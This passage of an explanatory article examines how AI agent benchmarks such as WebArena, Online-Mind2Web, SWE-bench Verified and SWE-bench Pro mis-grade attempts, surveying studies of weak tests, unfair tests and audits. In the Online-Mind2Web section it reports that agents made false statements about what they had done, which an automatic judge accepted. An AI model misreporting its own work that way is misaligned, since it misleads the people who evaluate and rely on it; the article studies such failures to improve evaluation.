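About half of the students' failures came from misreading the task, giving an incomplete answer or leaving something unfinished. For example, some gave a travel distance when the task asked for a time, or a name without the email address. The human score therefore measures what competent people do at a normal pace, and a careful person could probably do better.

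Agents have since caught up:

| Agent | Date | Score | How the score differs from the original set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent | 2023 | 14.4% | |
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | 58.1% | Prompts with hints about each site |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 68.0% | Different model and prompt for `fuzzy_match`; average of five runs |
| WebTactix | February 2026 | 74.3% | Leaves out 13 tasks |
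| cotomi Act | May 2026 | 75.7% | People checked every verdict |

*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of these scores, for a browser agent built at the Japanese company NEC. The agent's prompts clarified the answer format but gave no hints for using particular sites. At each step, the agent generates several possible actions and selects one, and it can split a long task among parallel copies of itself. Without these two methods, it scored 74.4%.

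Oyamada and colleagues also report 80.4% on the tasks from the human study, slightly above the students' 78.2%. They count 179 tasks in this group, though the original paper mentions 170. The difference is about four tasks, which is too small to show that the agent is better than the students. The result does show that agents have closed the 64-point gap that existed in 2023.

The last column of the table makes exact rankings doubtful. Oyamada and colleagues had three annotators check every automatic verdict because they found that the grader made a significant number of errors, both passing failed tasks and failing successful ones. This probably makes their score more accurate, but less comparable with scores taken directly from the grader. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of published results, WebTactix completed 594 tasks, and its score of 74.3% excludes 13 tasks marked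 N/A. If those 13 counted as failures, the score would be 73.2%.

Some developers have switched to *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks that repairs faulty checks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports a score of 67.3% on it.

The program around the model also affects the result, as it does on SWE-bench. On 82 tasks from the repaired version, Oyamada and colleagues raised one open model's success rate from 40.6% to 53.3% by adding a written description of what had changed on the page since the last step.

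### The case for checking results

Unlike Mind2Web, which compares actions step by step, WebArena accepts any valid route. Zhou and colleagues argued that checking the result is also more reliable than comparing the text of actions. Comparing actions can understate a failure. In the forum task, an agent might find the right community, open the form and write a good question, but forget to submit it. Most of its actions would match a human's, but WebArena would give the attempt zero because nothing was posted.

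Another advantage is that very different agents can take the same test. One may work from screenshots and click on coordinates, while another reads the accessibility tree and refers to elements by number. Their actions would look nothing alike, but the same check can evaluate the forum posts they produce.

Zhou and colleagues presented WebArena as combining realistic, working websites with varied tasks and checks on the result. Earlier benchmarks had some of these features. MiniWoB++, for example, checked whether agents achieved the goal, but on simplified pages.

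WebArena's annotators decided in advance which results would count as success. The criterion is therefore most reliable when a task has one clear result, such as a repository with a given name, and less reliable when people could reasonably disagree about the right result.

### Why the grader has to own the site

These checks work only on websites that the evaluator controls. The forum check treats the latest post as the agent's, but on the real Reddit, other people would post in the meantime. The check for Samantha Jones is correct only as long as no other customer cancels more orders. A real shop wouldn't give outsiders the access that a database query needs, and nobody can reset the shop after an agent buys something.

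WebArena's control over its websites limits how many it can cover. It has four main websites, and adding another means finding suitable software, filling it with data and writing new checks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the difficulty of copying modern websites limits the variety of any benchmark of this type. An agent could do well on one shop built with Magento but struggle with shops that arrange their menus and filters differently.

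Xue and colleagues' alternative, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. To build it, they examined 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They kept or rewrote some of the tasks, took others from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. They excluded sites with strong bot protection and promise to replace tasks that stop working.

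Fixed rules for checking success soon stop working on live sites. The correct address may change when a company redesigns its website, and the best-rated product or cheapest flight may be different tomorrow. Some live benchmarks avoid the second problem by asking only questions whose answers don't change, but that rules out many ordinary uses of the web.

Xue and colleagues instead had people judge the attempts. At least two annotators examined the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots of each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. By this standard, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and four of the other five agents completed about 30%. Several agents had much higher previously reported scores, some close to 90%, on WebVoyager, another benchmark that uses live websites. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference partly to WebVoyager's easier tasks and partly to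 its automatic judge, which often accepted agents' false statements about what they had done.

Human judgment is slow, so they also built an automatic judge called WebJudge. A language model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones. A long attempt can produce more than 100 screenshots, too many for the model to process together, but the last one alone may not show whether the agent set the right filters earlier. Finally, the model decides whether the attempt succeeded, based on the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's closing message, since that may be untrue.

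With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict in 85.7% of cases, and the success rates it calculated differed from those based on human verdicts by 3.8 points on average. The difference in success rates is small because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out. If the human verdicts are correct, the published rates imply that WebJudge wrongly rejected about 29 of Operator's 300 attempts and wrongly accepted about 20, which made Operator's success rate only three points too low.

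A model judge can estimate an agent's overall success fairly well on websites that evaluators don't control, but it is less reliable on a single attempt. WebArena's rules also produce some wrong verdicts, but when a check relies only on fixed text, anyone can read the rule and see why an attempt passed or failed.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 67.3% on the repaired version of WebArena. The two benchmarks use different tasks and grade them differently, so the higher score doesn't mean live websites are easier for agents.

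## When a patch passes the tests but does not resolve the issue

A patch can pass every test on SWE-bench's list and still be wrong. Researchers in automatic bug repair had the same problem before language models. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests, and "correct" only if the program then does what it is supposed to do. Estimates of the share of plausible patches on SWE-bench Verified that are wrong range from about 8% to 20%, partly because the studies use different definitions of "wrong".

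### How a wrong patch gets through

Suppose a library has a function called `median`. For a list with an even number of values, it should return the average of the two middle ones, but it returns the higher of the two. A user reports that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 comes out as 3. A developer fixes the calculation and adds one test, which checks that `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` equals 2.5. An agent that sees only the issue and the old code writes this:

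```
def median(values):
    values.sort()
    n = len(values)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return sum(values) / n
    return values[n // 2]
```

For lists of even length, this code averages all the values instead of the middle two. The new test passes because the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, the same as the median. The older tests, on lists of odd length, also pass. But for 1, 2, 3 and 100, the function returns 26.5 instead of the median, 2.5.

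The test checks only one of infinitely many possible lists. A developer who only wanted to confirm the fix would be unlikely to choose numbers for which averaging the whole list gives the wrong answer.

The patch is also faulty because `values.sort()` reorders the caller's own list, whereas the old code sorted a copy. If another part of the library prints survey answers in the order they arrived, the answers may now come out sorted. The library may have a test that would catch this, but SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request edited.

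To find out how often tests leave gaps like these, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, made small changes to the gold patches of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, such as reversing a condition or moving a boundary. They filtered out changes that seemed to have no effect on behavior and ran the benchmark's tests on the rest. In 385 tasks (77%), at least one altered patch passed. They then examined 77 of those tasks to see what the tests had missed:

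| Gap in the tests | Tasks | Example from Django |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 | The test tries one of several security settings for a database connection |
| Part of the changed code never runs | 15 | The test covers a user's custom version of a function but not the default |
| The check is too loose | 13 | The test compares the contents of some pages but not whether they are `Page` objects |
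| The surroundings are too clean | 6 | The test never runs with a password already set on the machine |

The 77% figure measures gaps in the tests, not how often agents make the mistakes those tests would miss. It may also be too high, because a language model helped decide which changes affected behavior, and some of the altered patches that passed may be harmless. Li and colleagues were able to write usable tests that distinguished the gold patch from an altered one for 211 tasks (42%).

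### UTBoost: adding tests

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, read the passing patches from a GPT-4-based agent on SWE-bench Verified and judged 12.5% of them incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete. Someone has to repeat this reading for every new agent, whereas a new test can be run on any number of patches.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, therefore had GPT-4o write extra tests. The model received the issue, the original tests and an outline of the codebase, and picked three files where new tests might belong. It narrowed these down to functions or classes, then to lines, and wrote tests to insert there. It produced 61 versions for each task, most of them at settings that make its output more varied. This cost about $1.60 per task.

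UTBoost then runs the new tests twice, once on the code with the gold patch and once on the code with the agent's patch. Since both patches should fix the same issue, the results should be the same:

P(T) = P′(T),

where P is the program with the gold patch, P′ is the program with the agent's patch, and T is the set of new tests. A mismatch makes the patch suspicious, but the new test could itself be at fault. Two of the researchers, each with four years of experience in software testing, therefore read the tests and patches and agreed on a verdict.

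UTBoost's main example comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. The library's `PolyFit` function fits a curve to a set of points, and resolving the issue meant making it handle missing values in x and y. A patch by IBM's agent SWE-1.0 removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test, which used data with missing values in both x and y. UTBoost added a test in which only x had a missing value, and IBM's patch raised the error while the gold patch worked.

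IBM's method can also pair values incorrectly without raising an error. Suppose the points are (1, 10), (missing, 20), (3, missing) and (4, 40). Removing the missing values from the x and y lists separately leaves 1, 3, 4 and 10, 20, 40. The lists have the same length, but 3 is now paired with 20, which belongs to a different point.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (7.7%) and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%). On those tasks, additional tests showed that 170 of the 599 agent patches that had passed in Lite (28%) and 92 of the 584 in Verified (16%) were incorrect.

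They also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. The harness searches the printed log for lines that match certain patterns, and it often misread tests whose log entries spanned several lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a test's description, as the test's name. More than half of the tasks in both Lite and Verified had such errors in their test lists. Most of these errors changed no verdicts, but correcting them showed that 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified had wrongly passed.

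The new tests and the improved log reader overturned 176 passing verdicts in Lite and 169 in Verified. This changed 18 of the 44 ranks on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on Verified. The scores changed much less, but many agents were so close that a few wrong verdicts could reorder them. On Verified, Amazon's Q Developer Agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the second-placed agent, devlo, fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

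The 5.2% is probably an underestimate. UTBoost can only examine a task if at least one agent has produced a passing patch for it, which was true of about 82% of the tasks in Verified. For those tasks, it finds a gap only if one of the passing patches is wrong in a way that the new tests detect.

### Comparing a patch with the human fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, began with a simpler remedy, running the tests that the developers had already written. For 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, they ran every test file in the repository. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the gold patch passed. They ran the tests 20 times with the gold patch to identify and exclude unreliable ones, and they ignored tests of coding style.

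Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) were wrong, which lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points. One of them changed how Django encodes session data, so Django's existing decoding function could no longer read it. Django had a test for that function, but it was in a file that the pull request had not edited. This evidence is strong because the tests came from the projects themselves and the human fix passed all of them.

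Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for mistakes that none of the developers' tests would catch. It gives a language model the gold patch, the agent's patch and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The test must call a function that the developers' tests also call directly, since developers are likely to care how such functions behave. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch to filter out unreliable tests.

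PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed all of the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Li and colleagues mistakenly cite the 29.6% as the share of patches that are incorrect.

Based on this sample, an estimated 11% of all passing patches are wrong. In the sample, 22 of the 77 suspicious patches were wrong, which scales to about 74 of all 260 suspicious patches. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but PatchDiff did not flag them, for a total of 97 out of 877. The three agents' scores would then be 6.4 points too high on average. This estimate counts all 51 undecided patches in the sample as correct. If they were all wrong, about 31% of passing patches would be wrong.

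### When a difference is an error

One clear error is in a patch for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Users who created a point with automatic evaluation switched off got the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even if the coordinates were real numbers. An agent called CodeStory wrote a patch that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. The gold patch repaired the check instead. The error message makes clear that imaginary coordinates are forbidden, so we can tell that CodeStory's patch is wrong without comparing it to the gold patch.

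A Matplotlib task was harder to judge. Users couldn't save a figure with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects in files, because pickle can't store the attached canvas, the object that displays the figure. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas before saving, and the loaded figure has none, whereas the gold patch makes the canvas available again after loading. The issue is a request for figures that can be saved and doesn't mention what should happen to the canvas, so Wang and colleagues left this patch undecided.

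In the four cases they judged correct, the fault lay with two gold patches that included changes unrelated to the issue and two generated tests that used invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behavior.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give a general way to sort such cases. Let B(T) be the behavior that the tests check, B(P) the behavior that the task's text requires, and B(G) everything the program does with the gold patch. In a well-made task,

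B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The tests check only part of what the text requires, and the gold patch does all that the text requires plus some things that its author happened to choose, such as the wording of a message. A patch that differs from the gold patch on something the text requires is wrong, even if no test notices. A patch that differs only in one of the author's free choices is a legitimate alternative.

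A test can therefore be unfair even though the gold patch passes it. Passing shows that the test's expectation is achievable, but whether it is required depends on the task's text, read together with the project's documented behavior. The boundary of B(P) is often unclear because issues leave a lot unspecified, and the Matplotlib canvas is a borderline case. The scheme also assumes that the original tests never require more than the text does, which isn't true of every SWE-bench task.

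Even when several people review a patch, they may disagree about whether it is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, five to a patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). None of the developers maintained the projects, so they too had to guess at unwritten requirements.

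*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) notes that no general procedure can determine whether two programs behave identically on every valid input. More tests can reveal further differences but can't prove there are none.

### What strengthened tests reject

Several groups have since tried to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified on a larger scale. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as UTBoost, uses GPT-5 to write new tests in two stages. The model first adds tests until they run as much as possible of the code related to the gold patch. It then writes subtly wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests that reject them.

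These tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from 30 agents. The top agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The tests that Li and colleagues built from their altered gold patches had a smaller effect, lowering the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

Yao and colleagues instead write new tests for each patch. A language model lists the task's requirements, looks for ones the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The gold patch has to pass the test and the agent's patch has to fail it. A second model then checks whether the task's text requires the tested behavior, without using the gold patch to infer requirements. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered GPT-5.6's score from 80.5% to 74.4%.

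| Study | How it checked patches again | Passing patches | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All of the developers' tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Li and colleagues | Generated tests based on altered gold patches | About 3,850 | 329 (8.5%) |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Generated tests based on code coverage and on wrong patches | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Yao and colleagues | Tests for each patch, checked against the task's text | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |

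The studies used different agents, so the table can't show how much of the gap between 8% and 20% comes from the tests. The methods behind the three similar figures may also find different errors. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on their ten agents' patches, it rejected 129, only 14 of which were among the 329 that their own tests rejected. If both sets of rejections are mostly right, each method misses many wrong patches that the other finds.

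Newer and harder benchmarks have the same problem. Yao and colleagues' method rejected 29.2% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with larger changes and several programming languages. On DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid weak tests, it rejected 43.5%, which lowered the overall success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. A likely reason is that larger tasks have more requirements, so an agent is more likely to miss one that the tests don't cover.

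### The price of stricter tests

Wu and colleagues point out that requiring every patch to pass additional tests can never increase the number of accepted patches. The false positive rate cannot rise, and the false negative rate cannot fall. A lower score therefore does not prove that the new tests are better, since bad tests would lower it too.

Suppose an agent resolves 60 of 100 issues, and the original tests accept all 60 correct patches and 15 of the 40 wrong ones. The agent scores 75%, which is 15 points too high. Stricter tests reject 12 of those 15 wrong patches but also nine of the correct ones, so the score drops to 54%, which is six points too low. The number of wrong verdicts falls only from 15 to 12.

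Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where their generated tests depended on details of the gold patch. In one of them, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display binary data. The developer's fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required the output to be no longer than that. A patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

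They corrected or removed the faulty tests before calculating their results. Excluding those 53 tasks would have reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so almost a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose generated tests needed repair.

The 53 tasks are 10.6% of the benchmark, which Yu, Cao and colleagues call their false negative rate. This figure doesn't measure the share of correct patches that the tests would reject. The team also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). These counts don't measure how often the tests were wrong, because the named categories all describe errors in the patches.

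At least one of the examples Yu, Cao and colleagues give is debatable. A Django issue asked for a database password to be passed to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches didn't, and they failed a new test that used a number as the password. A careful programmer might well add the conversion, but the issue as they summarize it doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

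Li and colleagues tried to remove unfair tests automatically. They rewrote each gold patch without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discarded any test that a rewritten version failed. A language model also screened out tests that seemed tied to the gold patch. This removed 23% of the candidate tests. The researchers then inspected 66 of the patches that the remaining tests rejected and found only one doubtful case. But the rewriting can't catch every unfair test. A rewritten version of the pytest fix would still cut the text at 42 characters and pass the unfair test, so only the language model's screening could remove that test.

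*SWE-Duel* (2026) measures this more directly. In its setup, one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another tries to repair it. The paper examines 50 repairs that failed only the hidden test and finds that 45 missed the bug, three were legitimate and two were ambiguous. One of the legitimate repairs correctly refused an invalid login token but reported a different error from the one the test expected. About 6% of these rejections were therefore wrong, though with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

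*SWEPatchTest* (2026) sets a much harder standard: the tests generated for a task must accept every correct patch in a pool and reject every incorrect one. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up met this standard on 9.2% of tasks, although its tests failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch, the human fix, on 59.3%. A single misjudged patch is enough to fail a task, and the benchmark labels patches as correct or incorrect by running the original tests, which can themselves be wrong. Even so, the gap shows that a test's ability to tell the old code from the human fix is weak evidence that it will judge other patches correctly.

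Tests written for some patches may also wrongly reject others. To save money, Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of their method, which examines a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. On DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, this version rejected 1,863 patches, but the full method, which examines each patch separately, had rejected only 49% of them. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. A strengthened benchmark also reuses tests, since it applies a fixed set to every patch submitted later.

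## When a correct patch fails the tests

It is harder to prove that SWE-bench rejected a correct patch than that it accepted a wrong one. Anyone can prove a patch wrong by writing a test that exposes the error. But when a patch fails a test, the patch may be faulty or the test may check for something the issue doesn't require. Deciding which means interpreting the issue, a few informal paragraphs written by a software user. Most evidence of wrongly rejected patches therefore comes from experienced programmers who read the tasks one at a time. In 2026 their findings helped persuade OpenAI to give up SWE-bench Verified and, five months later, to withdraw its support for the benchmark it had recommended instead.

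### Requirements the agent can't see

Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a program. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the optional labels for what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable labelled as text. The developer who fixed this put part of the fix in a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name.

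The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`, and an agent can solve the user's problem without it. But the test file imports that name, so Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this case to illustrate "narrow" tests, which enforce implementation details not stated in the task. OpenAI now calls them overly strict tests. Jimenez and colleagues' filter against unguessable names looked for import errors, so it should have removed this task, but it didn't.

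OpenAI's other example, sympy-18199, concerns the function `nthroot_mod`. Given a, n and p, it should find every number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, the function doesn't return 0, even though 0⁵ and 17² both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

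An agent can fix the missing 0 in `nthroot_mod`'s results with a short extra check. But the developer's pull request resolved three issues with the function, and one of its changes made the function work when the modulus p is not prime. The task's text includes only the issue about the missing 0, while its tests come from the whole pull request. OpenAI saw models fix the missing 0 correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. It first called such tests "wide" and now calls the problem an underspecified prompt, meaning that the task's text omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce.

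The description of the pylint task covers the whole job, but the tests accept only one way of doing it. Testing the finished diagram instead of the helper function could fix this. The description of the sympy task leaves out part of the job, so that task needs either a longer description or fewer tests.

Some tests require both behavior that the issue never requests and wording that the agent can't know. In scikit-learn-14520, for example, a user asks why a setting called `copy` has no effect. The test requires the code to warn that the setting is obsolete, using the exact words that the developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't read.

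*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date-entry form crashed if someone submitted a very large year, month or day. According to the issue, the form only has to stop crashing, but the test also requires it to return the text "0-0-0". The form already returns whatever the user typed for other invalid dates, so a careful programmer might well do the same here, and that patch would fail.

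### Making SWE-bench Verified

Researchers noticed these problems within a year of SWE-bench's release. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers of the Agentless agent inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously good at working on their own, so scores that understated their ability were also a safety problem. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Applicants first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on two main questions: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the fail-to-pass tests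 would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task was unsuitable.

OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single reviewer could exclude a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other major problems removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI then chose 500 of these, keeping as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

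The rule probably removed many sound tasks, as OpenAI acknowledged, but it made the remaining ones more trustworthy. GPT-4o, running in the best open-source agent program of the time, scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected after removing tasks that nobody could pass.

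The reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the software, though they had time to get to know it. They also had to predict which valid patches a test would reject, and someone who has already read the test can easily overlook an unstated requirement in it.

### The tasks that models kept failing

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

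They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Converting OpenAI's percentages into numbers of tasks gives:

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Underspecified prompt | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No material flaw found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |

The audit therefore found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, all of which o3 had trouble with. Flawed tasks are more common in that group because even an excellent model will usually fail a task whose tests reject most correct patches. The true share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could be higher than 16%, since the engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks, but it is unlikely to be close to 59%.

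Flawed tasks can account for a larger share of failures as models improve. A model that solves 40% of the tasks fails 300 of them, and at most 82 of those failures can come from the flaws that OpenAI found. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the model that scores 80.9% also solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, about 51 of its 95 failures would be on flawed tasks. At scores that high, a gain of two or three points could easily come from meeting unstated requirements more often.

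### One issue in 27

METR, which evaluates AI models, got a more favourable result on the same benchmark. It asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review agents' patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Most of these patches had passed the tests, but the maintainers also reviewed 31 that had failed, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). METR cites this to support its assumption, in its main study of merge decisions, that the grader never rejects a good patch.

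Both results can be correct because OpenAI assessed tasks and METR assessed patches. A flawed task produces a false negative only when an agent submits a correct patch for it. If an agent misunderstands the sympy issue and its patched code still doesn't return 0, the patch should fail, even though the tests can also reject correct patches.

METR's agents were also weaker. They used models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and failed between about a third and two thirds of the 95 tasks in its main study. If flawed tasks are as common among those 95 tasks as in the whole benchmark, most of the failures were on sound tasks. OpenAI examined the tasks that remained difficult for a strong model after 64 attempts, where flaws are much more common.

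METR's figure is also too uncertain to show that false negatives are rare. Even if the sample were random, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 18%. METR notes that it didn't choose the 31 patches at random, but took them from a pilot and a later check. Its maintainers also applied a stricter standard than correctness, since they could reject working code for poor style.

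Aggarwal and Hu's method compares hard and easy tasks across the whole benchmark. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, only the text and tests of each task. They asked each model to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task but not the tests or the original fix. The model then scored the task from 1 to 4 on whether every correct fix those developers might reasonably write would pass the fail-to-pass tests. A score of 3 or more meant that some reasonable fix would fail, and a task counted as overspecified if both models scored it that high.

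Aggarwal and Hu checked this method on tasks whose quality people had already assessed. The two models flagged 100 of 112 tasks known to have unfair tests (89%) and four of 94 tasks believed to be fine (4%). The 4% may be too low, because at least 90% of the leading agents had solved each of the tasks believed to be fine, and the models may make more mistakes on harder tasks.

They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%). They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. This fits both earlier results, since reviewers will find unfair tests in most of the hardest tasks but in few ordinary ones.

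Aggarwal and Hu then tested whether the flags were related to patch rejections. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the flagged tasks' tests to remove unstated requirements, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. Counting those patches as successful would raise the score of each of the 30 submissions by 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points.

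Some of these patches may be wrong, since looser tests also let more wrong patches through. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests rejected many correct patches, but the full 12 points is best read as an upper estimate.

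It is unclear whether the 117 flagged tasks include the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its label for each task. Other researchers therefore can't check individual judgments or recalculate old scores without the flawed tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro puts the requirements in writing

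When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. Most published scores use the 731 public tasks. Scale AI keeps the rest private, partly to check whether models have adapted to the public ones.

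Larger changes involve more names, messages and design choices, so tests can reject valid work in more ways. SWE-bench Pro tries to prevent this by giving the agent more information. People rewrote each problem statement and added missing information from the developers' discussions and code changes. They also wrote a list of requirements based on the tests. For example, if a test checks for an exact error message, a requirement gives that message. Where necessary, a separate section lists the names of the functions and classes that the tests use.

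These additions would have helped with both of OpenAI's examples from Verified, because the agent would have seen the name `get_annotation` in the pylint task and a requirement about non-prime values of p in the sympy task. People also read the fail-to-pass tests and removed those that were irrelevant or too broad. To find unreliable tests, the team ran each set three times and dropped any test that didn't pass every time.

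The extra information also changes what the benchmark measures. A programmer working from a vague bug report has to decide what the software should do, and a detailed list of requirements removes many of those decisions. Wu and colleagues therefore treat resolving an original issue and following an edited specification as different conditions, and argue that benchmarks should report where added requirements came from. Deng, Da and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may be too prescriptive and that the tests may still reject correct solutions.

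### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run tests and read the surrounding code, which often showed that an apparently vague instruction had an obvious meaning in that project. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced engineers assessed each task and formed their own opinions before looking at the automated analysis.

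| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 suspicious tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 public tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks whose main flaw was weak tests, as a share of all 731 | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit, this is a share of the whole public set. It counts only flawed tasks that the filter picked out, so any that it missed would raise the figure. The two reviews agreed less about the type of flaw than about whether a task had one. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels.

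Among the "broken" tasks, OpenAI found overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, as in Verified, but also tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent must let people register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

OpenAI's fourth category is misleading prompts, which point the agent toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalog. The task description specifies a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

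Sometimes a correct patch fails because the test itself is wrong. Flipt is a program that switches features of other software on and off according to rules. One of these rules, "is not one of", should be true when a value isn't in a list. The developers first made it behave like "is one of" by mistake, and wrote tests that expected the wrong results. They later corrected this, but the benchmark took its task from the earlier version. One test supplies the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects false when the answer should be true. An agent fails this test if it implements the rule as described and passes if it repeats the developers' mistake.

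Running the tests before and after the gold patch can't detect this, because the gold patch and the test share the same error.

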